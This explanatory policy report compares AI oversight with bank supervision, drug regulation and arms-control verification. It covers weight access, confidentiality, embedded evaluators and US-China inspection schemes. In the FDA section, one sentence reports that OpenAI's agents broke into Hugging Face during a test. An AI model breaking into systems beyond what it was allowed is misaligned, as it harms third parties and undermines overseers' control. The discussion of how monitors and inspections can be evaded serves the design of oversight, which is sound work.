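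Export controls can also prevent disclosure. Sending controlled technology abroad counts as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States. If the United States put export controls on a model's weights, European regulators could demand access that American law forbade the developer to give.

### China's review before release

Chinese regulators examine AI services before companies offer them to the public. Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. When officials inspect a service, the company must explain its training data and algorithms and provide any necessary technical and data support. The rules do not mention weights, but officials could interpret "support" to include them, and a Chinese company would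 find it hard to refuse.

China built this system mainly to control the content AI services give their users. MacCarthy thinks the authorities could easily adapt it to cover dangerous capabilities. He also writes that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. Alibaba's closed flagship model and Beijing's proposed ban on exporting some AI tools are consistent with this. MacCarthy does not cite a law that requires closure, so it seems to be a policy direction rather than a rule in force. If the government imposes closure, foreign researchers would lose the access that Chinese regulators would keep.

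### Trade secrets as property

An American developer's main constitutional argument against handing over weights would probably come from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The agency could publish some of the data and use them to evaluate competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation.

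The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so breaching that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, Congress had made clear how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto could accept those terms as a condition of registration, and had no reasonable expectation of secrecy beyond them. Where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not get an order stopping the programme.

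Weights would probably qualify as trade secrets, because they are valuable and developers work hard to keep them secret. A law that let an agency hold weights only for testing, and made this clear in advance, would have a good chance of surviving under *Monsanto*. The government would face more legal risk if it promised to use the weights only for tests and then used them for its own purposes or gave them to a contractor. A court might also treat models trained before the law existed differently from later ones.

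The Supreme Court has since weakened the argument from voluntary exchange. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government could not take part of a farmer's raisin crop as a condition of letting him sell the rest. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and information on their dangers. Lawyers would therefore argue over whether an AI model is more like a pesticide or a raisin crop. A model that can help design a weapon seems closer to a pesticide, but the weights are the product itself, whereas Monsanto handed over only data about its product.

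Disclosure to the public carries much more legal risk than disclosure to a regulator. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that made them give the state a list of the ingredients in each brand. The state could publish the lists if doing so might improve public health. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies, though its judges disagreed on the reasoning. Publication would have destroyed the companies' trade secrets without compensation, and the lead opinion did not accept that permission to sell cigarettes was a fair exchange.

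By the same logic, a government that forced a developer to publish its weights might have to pay their full value, which could be billions of dollars for a leading model. Confidential sharing preserves most of that value as long as the weights stay secret. If thieves stole them from a government laboratory, the developer would be harmed about as much as by forced publication, but it is unclear whether a court would consider a careless leak a taking.

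### Searches and requests for public records

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. When an agency demands a company's records, it usually has to give the company a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), striking down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. The Court recognised an exception for closely regulated industries but said it had found only four, including firearms dealing and mining, and no court has added AI development to them.

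A written demand for weights, with time to challenge it, would therefore be easier to defend in court than a surprise visit to a data centre. S. 2938 does not provide a special procedure for objections, and its fines would grow by $1 million a day while a developer contested a demand. A court might require a way to object without accumulating these fines.

Once an agency holds a model, journalists or competitors might request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from others. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Weights that an agency received on a promise of secrecy should easily qualify for this exemption. A separate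 exemption covers classified material.

It is less clear whether the agency could withhold its own test results, because it produced them rather than obtaining them from the developer. It might have to release parts that reveal no secrets, which could help outsiders judge its work. California avoided some of this uncertainty by exempting incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law.

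### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit when governments can demand foreign companies' source code. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of letting a company from another member country sell its software. Regulators may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if they guard against unauthorised disclosure.

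Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and Britain, has a similar ban, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It lacks an exception for investigations as explicit as the USMCA's. Both agreements also let members act to protect their essential security interests, which a government would surely invoke for a model that could help build weapons.

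Neither clause mentions weights. A regulator could argue that weights are not source code, since nobody wrote them as instructions. They are not obviously an algorithm expressed in source code either, because the developer stores them separately from the code. A developer could answer that weights determine how a model behaves, as source code does in ordinary software, so a government that demanded them would defeat the purpose of the clause. The regulator's argument fits the wording better, but no trade panel has decided the question.

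The clauses protect only companies from other member states. The USMCA would not stop the US government from demanding OpenAI's weights, but OpenAI could cite it if Canada demanded them. As an American company, OpenAI could not cite the CPTPP, because the United States is not a member.

If a panel treated weights as source code, Canada would find it hard to defend a law requiring every developer to deposit its weights before selling a model, unless it used the security exception. A Canadian regulator that asked for one American model during a specific investigation, and kept it secure, could rely on the USMCA's exception for such requests.

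## Confidential supervision in banking and drug regulation

Bank and drug regulators have had legal powers to see companies' secrets for decades, and their experience shows what confidential oversight can achieve and where it fails. American bank examiners keep secret almost everything they learn about an individual bank. Drug regulators keep a manufacturer's processes secret but publish much of their reasoning about the drugs they approve.

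### How examiners supervise a bank

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide bank supervision among themselves. Their examiners visit a small bank every 12 to 18 months. At the largest banks, resident examiners work on site all year, reading internal reports, attending meetings and questioning staff.

Under the CAMELS system, examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 overall and on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. When they find a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a confidential instruction to fix it. A bank that does not fix the problem may eventually face formal enforcement and a fine, according to *Wall Street banks push Fed to future-proof supervision overhaul, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story on Zawya.

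The secrecy rules bind banks as well as examiners. Part 261 of the Federal Reserve's regulations (eCFR) defines confidential supervisory information to include nonpublic information that the Federal Reserve creates or obtains through its supervision, such as examination reports and scores. Under Section 261.20 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), this information is the Federal Reserve's property, even when the bank has a copy. With some exceptions, nobody may disclose it without written permission from the Federal Reserve's General Counsel. A bank therefore can't advertise a good score, and Mondaq's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* notes that it generally can't publicly challenge a bad one either.

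The exceptions let a bank share confidential supervisory information to get ordinary help. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) dropped a proposal that would have required banks to get approval before sharing the information with consultants and contractors. The FDIC and the OCC have stricter rules, but their 2026 proposals would generally let banks share the information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without seeking approval each time, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026).

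Courts protect much of the same material through the bank examination privilege, which lets an agency refuse to hand over its opinions and recommendations in a lawsuit. The privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank cannot waive it. It does not cover purely factual material, and a judge can override it for a good enough reason.

### Candour and the fear of runs

Regulators give two main reasons for this secrecy. The first is that bankers will speak more frankly if their admissions stay private. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) calls protection from public disclosure necessary for the "candid information exchange" that supervision depends on.

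The second is that publishing a bad score could cause a bank to fail. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $20 million in cash, and loans worth $90 million if it waits for repayment but only $70 million if it must sell them at once. The bank is sound because its assets are worth $110 million. But if every depositor withdraws on the same day, it can raise only $90 million and fails. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first, and publishing a score of 4 would give every depositor that expectation at the same time.

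Reuters reports that lenders also criticize the secrecy of bank supervision, blaming it for a culture of unaccountability among supervisors. A bank that thinks an examiner is wrong cannot appeal to public opinion, and outsiders cannot tell whether examiners treat similar banks alike.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of many technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $211 billion. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw money. The bank failed on March 10, 2023, and seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of the bank.

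The supervisors had known about many of the bank's weaknesses. In November 2021 they sent it six findings about its management of liquidity (its ability to pay out cash), but continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. In May 2022 they criticised the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit, and that summer they downgraded the bank's overall score from 2 to 3. They had noted weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in three successive annual examinations without issuing a formal finding. They started work on an informal enforcement agreement in August 2022 but hadn't delivered it when the bank failed.

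The Federal Reserve blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but it also concluded that supervisors underestimated the bank's problems and acted too weakly on those they found. One reason it gave was a policy change that reduced standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog considers this the Fed's most interesting and vaguest conclusion.

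When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Reuters counts 19 open matters requiring attention (MRAs), presumably leaving out the more urgent findings that required immediate attention. Most of the 19 did not concern the problems that caused the bank to fail. Banks cite this as evidence that examiners spend too much effort on minor faults.

Depositors and investors could not see the findings, the lower score or the draft agreement, which were all confidential. But the most important number was in the bank's public accounts for 2022, which showed an unrealised loss of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. Few depositors seem to have reacted until March 8, when the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. They withdrew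 $42 billion the next day.

If the Federal Reserve had published its findings in 2021, the bank's directors might have fixed the problems, or the run might have come earlier. The case shows that deep access is not enough, because the supervisors had most of the relevant facts and the legal power to act on them, and the run still happened. An AI evaluator with access to every file in a company could fail in the same way.

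The public learned all this only because the bank failed. The review was published with what Shearman's *The Regulatory Post Mortem* calls a "trove" of confidential supervisory information. When supervision works, such information stays confidential, so outsiders learn mostly about its failures and cannot tell how often it succeeds.

Secrecy also makes it easier to weaken supervision unnoticed. In January 2026, Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reported that some examiners had lost assignments after banks complained about them to Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official in charge of supervision. Bowman says that examiners had focused too much on paperwork and that her reforms will help them spot real risks. The Federal Reserve now issues matters requiring attention (MRAs) only for material financial risks and raises smaller problems as nonbinding "observations",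 a tool it had dropped in 2013. Two former officials told Reuters that banks had mostly ignored observations before the 2008 financial crisis. Outsiders cannot compare examiners' files from before and after the change to see whether Bowman is right.

### How drug regulators protect trade secrets

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial results, data on individual patients and a full description of how it makes the drug. FDA statisticians often rerun the company's analyses on those data, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. Federal law forbids FDA staff from revealing trade secrets, and manufacturing processes usually stay confidential even after approval.

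A drug master file lets a supplier disclose a secret manufacturing process to the FDA without revealing it to the supplier's customer. Suppose one company makes an active ingredient by a secret process, and another company presses it into tablets. The supplier files the details with the FDA and gives the tablet maker a letter that allows the agency to consult the file. The tablet maker includes the letter in its application, and FDA reviewers read the file when they review the application. If they find a fault in the process, they explain it to the supplier and tell the tablet maker only that the file has a deficiency.

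AI companies could use a similar arrangement, because many businesses build products on models they did not develop. A firm selling diagnostic software to hospitals may have to satisfy a medical regulator about a model whose training and weaknesses it cannot examine. The model's developer could file these details with the regulator once and let each customer's application refer to them. The file would not need to contain the weights. Drug suppliers must also notify the companies that rely on their files when they change a process. A similar duty would help businesses whose AI supplier often updates its model.

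When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it has to publish its main review documents within 30 days. A 2007 law requires these documents to include a summary of important disagreements, both with the company and within the review team. Bank examiners publish nothing like this. An AI institute could publish similar summaries without revealing much about a model, and readers would learn whether a "passed" verdict had been close.

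### What outsiders found in the regulators' files

Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants to check what doctors could read in medical journals. Companies had to register the trials with the FDA beforehand and say what they would measure, so the agency knew about trials that never reached a journal. The researchers got the reviews of newer drugs from the agency's website and those of older drugs from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act.

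| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs' average benefit also looked about a third larger in the published articles than in the FDA's data.

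The FDA had the more accurate record in its files and was not misled, but doctors chose treatments from a record that favoured the companies. Turner and colleagues did not show that any of the drugs was useless. AI developers likewise choose which of their internal tests to describe in public. A confidential verifier that gives its full findings only to the government could leave customers in the same position as those doctors.

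Full trial reports allowed outsiders to question the case for Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug. Governments had stockpiled it at great expense, partly because a 2003 analysis found that it reduced complications such as pneumonia. Journals had published only two of the ten trials in that analysis in full. Reviewers from Cochrane, a research network that assesses medical evidence, began asking for the underlying reports in 2009. They obtained parts of some from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2011 and 77 full reports from Roche in 2013. In 2014, Jefferson and colleagues concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and often caused nausea. They found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications.

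The argument continued after their conclusion. Dobson and colleagues (2015), funded by Roche through a research foundation, reanalysed individual patient data and found fewer hospital admissions among treated patients with confirmed influenza. Regulators with access to the evidence had also disagreed. The American label stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, while the European label reported a reduction in some complications. Full access did not lead experts to a single reading, but it let them see which choices in the analysis produced each answer, which a confidential verdict from one agency cannot do.

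### Publishing trial reports and rejection letters

In 2014 the EMA adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with applications for new medicines. Companies may propose redactions, but the agency decides whether to accept them. The first reports appeared in 2016. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected two companies' argument that such reports are confidential as a whole, so a company has to explain why publishing a particular passage would harm it. Publication also takes staff and money. The EMA suspended most of it at the end of 2018, when Brexit forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it for new active substances in 2023.

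The FDA kept rejections secret for longer. When it declines to approve an application, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems, and for years it left companies to disclose what the letters said. In a 2015 *BMJ* study led by Lurie, FDA staff compared 61 of these letters with the companies' announcements. The announcements included only 14% of the separate points in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and one announcement mentioned this.

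In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, all for products it had since approved. It released another 89 that September, including letters about products it had not approved, and promised to publish future letters promptly. It still removes trade secrets and personal data. The 2015 study gives an AI verifier a strong reason to publish its own summary rather than rely on the developer's. Banking rules instead prevent selective disclosure by barring the bank from announcing its score. That protection may weaken. According to ABA Banking Journal (2026), the OCC's proposal would let banks share supervisory information publicly in some circumstances without first notifying the agency.

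### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with resident bank examiners. According to the summary in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators put examiners inside to notice dangerous risks in time. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

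The most obvious difference between bank examiners and METR is legal power. Examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it, while METR can only investigate and report. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that evaluators whom a company picks, restricts and can ignore would look much like an internal compliance department (CNBC's report appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026).

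However, METR's terms with Anthropic allow it to publish its conclusions, which bank examiners may not do. METR has to rely on publicity because it cannot compel Anthropic to act, whereas examiners had that power over Silicon Valley Bank. Publicity may be enough when a fault would drive away customers or alarm a regulator, but it offers little protection if the company decides that the commercial gain from a release is worth the criticism.

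Staff numbers are another weak point. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Large banks do have more examiners, but they also have far more employees and businesses to examine. In 2012 about 110 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase, according to press reports at the time, and the bank still lost more than $6 billion on trades in a unit where none of them was stationed. More evaluators at Anthropic would help, but only if they worked in the right places.

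SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, and that social ties like those of METR's staff would probably disqualify an accountant from an audit. Banking has the same difficulty, and Hill acknowledges that critics often accuse supervisors of growing too close to banks. A government can at least rotate examiners and restrict the jobs they take afterwards.

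The practice of stationing supervisory staff inside a company seems to transfer well to AI. Resident staff can learn how a developer works, notice changes and inspect a model without taking its weights off the premises. They can also be bound to secrecy. Clubic reports that METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work, which is a stricter separation than ordinary office confidentiality. But such a team lacks official authority and public funding, and the company that invites it in cannot provide either.

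### Proposals to supervise or license developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would forbid activities such as training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless the developer accepted government supervision. Supervisors would get regular reports, attend internal meetings and interview employees. At first they would mainly spread good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. Wills argues that supervision suits a technology whose dangers are uncertain, because officials can learn before they write detailed rules.

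Wills admits that supervisors with discretion may act arbitrarily, defer to an industry that can offer them much higher salaries, or become targets for hackers. Secrecy can also hinder their early task, because a safety practice they learn at one company may be a trade secret that they cannot share with another. Hill warns that continuous supervision is expensive and may favour large firms that can afford it.

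Other proposals borrow parts of the same approach. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests starting with broad safety principles and close oversight of frontier developers, possibly by regulators based permanently in their offices. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that finance is a more useful precedent than nuclear power, even though nuclear accidents more closely resemble the AI disasters people fear. In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is a private body that regulates stockbrokers, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and gets its funding from industry fees. An AI version could probably pay staff more than a government agency could, but its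 budget would depend on the companies it examined.

Drug regulation is the stronger model of approval because nobody may sell a drug until the regulator has accepted the evidence for it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei came close to asking for this in June, when he called for mandatory tests for several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for government power to block dangerous models. *Certified Safe* (2024) also recommends that governments seriously consider approval regulation and start building the capacity for it.

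Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that the drug model would work for AI if governments copied it directly. A drug is a defined substance with a stated use, whereas developers can update an AI model and customers can use it for thousands of purposes. Drug trials estimate known types of harm in a sample of patients, but nobody knows the full range of harms an advanced model might cause. It is also unclear which company should seek approval, since one may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell it.

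FDA practice suggests partial answers to some of these doubts. Makers of approved drugs need FDA approval before major manufacturing changes but can report minor ones once a year. An AI regulator could sort updates similarly, although small changes to a model are harder to recognise as harmless. The FDA's oversight also begins before a drug is sold, since a company must submit its plans and wait 30 days before first testing the drug on people. A comparable rule for AI would cover testing and internal use, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of unreleased models.

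### Why weights need more than secrecy rules

The usual objection to these comparisons is that a stolen examination file harms a company, while stolen weights are themselves dangerous. This slightly understates the danger of bank files, since a leak could start a run that spreads to other banks, but governments can contain a run. In March 2023 the American authorities guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, including those above the insurance limit. They would have no comparable way to protect people after a thief had copied a dangerous model.

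The objection applies much more to supervisors keeping a copy of the weights than to supervisors examining them. A bank examiner checks that a bank owns the bonds it claims to own and leaves them where they are. The intruders at the OCC and the EMA got emails and documents because those were what the agencies held. If AI supervisors examined weights only on the developer's machines, they would hold similar material, such as test reports, interview notes and assessments of safeguards. Banking's secrecy rules could cover most of that with few changes. A working jailbreak or a list of unfixed software flaws would need stronger protection, because a thief could use it immediately.

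Those rules would be a poor defence for weights in custody. They set out what honest people may disclose, and employees who break them risk dismissal or prosecution. Neither penalty would deter a foreign intelligence service. An agency that held weights would also need physical security like that at Los Alamos.

The fear of bank runs gives little reason to keep verdicts on AI models secret, because customers who stop using a model that failed a safety test don't make it less safe for everyone else. A bad verdict could hurt the developer's income or share price, but a drug rejection does the same to a drug company. The better reasons for secrecy are to encourage candour, protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. These justify removing particular passages from a report, and perhaps keeping what individual employees said confidential, but they seldom justify hiding the conclusion.

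Even justified secrecy can have an end date. The OCC proposes a 25-year limit on heightened confidentiality for its supervisory information. That would be far too long for most findings about AI, because open models have recently matched closed ones within months and today's training methods will probably have little commercial value in a few years. An AI supervisor could keep redacted passages secret for two years by default and require the developer to justify any extension. Instructions for building a weapon would stay secret for as long as they were useful. METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating could come out after two years, when readers could compare them with how fast the technology had actually advanced.

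## Verification between rival states

The United States and China answer to no common authority, so they have no verifier that both trust by default. A bank examiner can order a bank to open its files because both answer to the same government. If Chinese inspectors came to examine an American developer's latest model, the Americans would fear that the inspectors had come to steal it, and the inspectors would fear that they were being shown a weaker model in its place. American inspections in China would raise the same fears.

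### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states seldom limit their weapons. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors would also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

In their model, one state promises not to build a weapon in return for concessions, and the other watches for cheating. In each period, a secret weapons programme succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring detects an unfinished one with probability τ. If we leave out the model's discount for future gains, cheating does not pay as long as

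[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. Suppose λ is 10%, S is 20 and k is 2. If the weapon is worth 100, monitoring must have at least a 33% chance of detecting the programme. If it is worth 200, the minimum rises to 89%.

Monitoring also has a maximum level, because closer monitoring reveals more secrets, and beyond some point the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. If that maximum were 50%, the states could agree to ban the first weapon but not the second.

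Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several arms races. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and the superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they expected to reveal little.

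Model weights look very hard to inspect. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be worst for a capability that is small, resembles civilian technology and sits close to other secrets. Weights fit on a hard drive, the same model can write business software and attack a network, and the weights are themselves the secret. However, a computer can run a model and release only an agreed result, which could let a state accept closer monitoring than it otherwise would.

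### Precedents from nuclear and chemical inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar difficulty. Before a state destroys a warhead under a treaty, its rival wants to confirm that the object is a real warhead, but the design is secret. One solution is an information barrier, in which a detector measures the object's radiation and a sealed computer analyses the measurement and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. Both sides still have to trust the computer. The host may suspect that it stores the measurement, and the inspector may suspect that the host has rigged it to show green.

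In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to verify a warhead without recording its secret design. The inspector sends neutrons through the object, and detectors behind it count how many pass through at each point. Before the test, the host secretly adds counts to the detectors. If a real warhead lets through 300 neutrons at one point and 700 at another, the host adds 700 counts to the first detector and 300 to the second, so that both reach 1,000 during the test. The inspector sees the same flat image for every real warhead and learns nothing about its design. A fake that let through 500 neutrons at the first point would bring that detector to 1,200, and the 200 extra counts would far exceed the usual random variation of about 32.

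The host could try to choose added counts that would make a fake warhead look real. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly picks which set goes behind the submitted object and which goes behind a warhead already known to be real. A host that rigged one set would have a 50% chance of being caught in each round, or 97% over five rounds. The 2014 results came from simulations, but some of the same researchers later demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes.

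This test shows that two objects are the same, which a hash commitment already does for files. Someone inspecting an AI model also needs to know what the model can do. The parts of the method that carry over to AI models are the limit on what the inspector sees and the random choice the inspector makes after the host has prepared the test.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent in one respect, because it opens commercial factories with trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the host must grant access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. The host can limit that access by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and restricting sample analysis to whether banned chemicals are present. If it denies full access, it must make every reasonable effort to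 address the concern that prompted the inspection in another way. States can reject individual inspectors in advance. The OPCW classifies the information its inspectors collect and binds its staff to secrecy.

The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections at chemical plants, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Managed access has therefore rarely been tested in a serious dispute. The deadline for granting access would also be far too long for AI, because a developer could move a 2.8-terabyte file of weights to another site in about 37 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

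### One inspection in a mutually trusted data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes small groups of computers that rival states could guard together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a similar arrangement a mutually trusted data centre, one that all parties believe will not leak their secrets. China might inspect an American model in such a facility.

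The American hosts build a metal-shielded room that blocks radio signals, and they control its doors and cables. The Chinese inspectors supply, seal and operate the computers inside. This lets the hosts prevent the weights from leaving and lets the inspectors trust the machines that produce the results.

Before the equipment enters the room, the Americans take apart a random sample of it to look for hidden transmitters or storage. If the Chinese had tampered with three of ten servers, dismantling three at random would give a 71% chance of finding at least one. If they had tampered with only one, the chance would be 30%. Modern chips are also very hard to examine for hidden functions, so the hosts would have to rely mainly on the shielding and on searching everyone who leaves.

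Once the room is closed, the Americans bring in the weights on an encrypted drive and load them. The inspectors compute the file's hash and compare it with hashes from randomly chosen machines that serve the model's users.

The inspectors then run the agreed tests. They might test the model on hacking exercises, fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities, or re-run segments of its training. The hosts watch the screens, so any secret test questions would have to run automatically without being displayed. Baker and colleagues note that secrets would be harder to protect if people chose experiments as they went along instead of running fixed tests.

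The inspectors leave the room with a sheet of paper listing, say, 20 pass-or-fail results. Even if a dishonest test program used every result to encode part of the weights, the inspectors would need more than a trillion visits to get the whole file. A greater danger is that they will remember some of the code.

The Chinese team cannot take the computers home, because the machines' memory has held the weights. The safest option is for both teams to watch every chip and drive being destroyed. Holding a 2.8-terabyte model would take at least 35 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $1 million at $30,000 each. That is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, but the teams could save money by leaving the machines sealed in the room for the next inspection.

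A Chinese team might insist on Chinese chips. The software would then have to be adapted, and differences in how the chips round numbers would complicate any re-run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and lists it among the projects that states should start early.

### Six layers of verification

A data centre like this tests only the models a state submits. To check everything a state does with thousands of AI chips over several months, Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle be enough to check compliance on its own, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

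| Layer | How it works | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the models, data and code they run | Needs research; states may distrust the chips' makers |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined sample the data passing between chips | Needs research and new equipment |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and other signals, and trusted computers compare them with the declared work | Needs research, sensors and trusted computers |
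| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected, private channel | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Could start soon; trained staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state uses spies and intercepted communications | Already in use; hard for other countries to check |

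The chip features would show most directly what a computer is doing, but they share the weaknesses of secure enclaves. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Taps and sensors would avoid that expense because technicians could attach them to chips already in use. Neither is ready, and both could carry hidden tools for spying or sabotage unless each side examined them closely.

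Some proposed chips would stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue. This would enforce an agreement as well as check it, but whoever issued the permission could also switch off a rival's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to accept even that without a veto, which it could use to block enforcement against its own violations.

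The three layers that rely on people are the most practical today, but they can fail together. If a government confines a forbidden project to a few dozen loyal people, there may be no whistleblower, no revealing interview and little for spies to find. The risks to informants also differ between countries, and Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from a state that wants to silence them.

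In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by 12 researchers from China and Western countries (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Auditors and inspectors seem to belong under oversight, cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and monitored chips and data centres under infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

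Proof-based methods may be the easiest to discuss, because neither side has to admit foreign inspectors. Cryptography can already prove certain facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data, as Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's security studies centre. For now, such proofs are practical only for models much smaller than the ones the two governments worry about.

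### Undeclared computing sites

According to Baker and colleagues, a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheating state will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to find. If inspectors examine every declared model thoroughly, the best place to cheat is an undeclared data centre.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Only a few factories make advanced chips, whereas a state could divide a large training run among many small sites. Inspectors could begin with existing technology by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to ensure that no one removes them.

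On later visits, inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of recounting them all. Suppose a state has registered one million chips and secretly moved 20,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 150 registered chips chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the state has moved only 2,000, that chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would have to check about 1,500 chips to raise it back to 95%.

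A chip could also help show where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after t milliseconds is at most

300 × t / 2

kilometres away. A reply within four milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. But the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have a different computer answer in its place.

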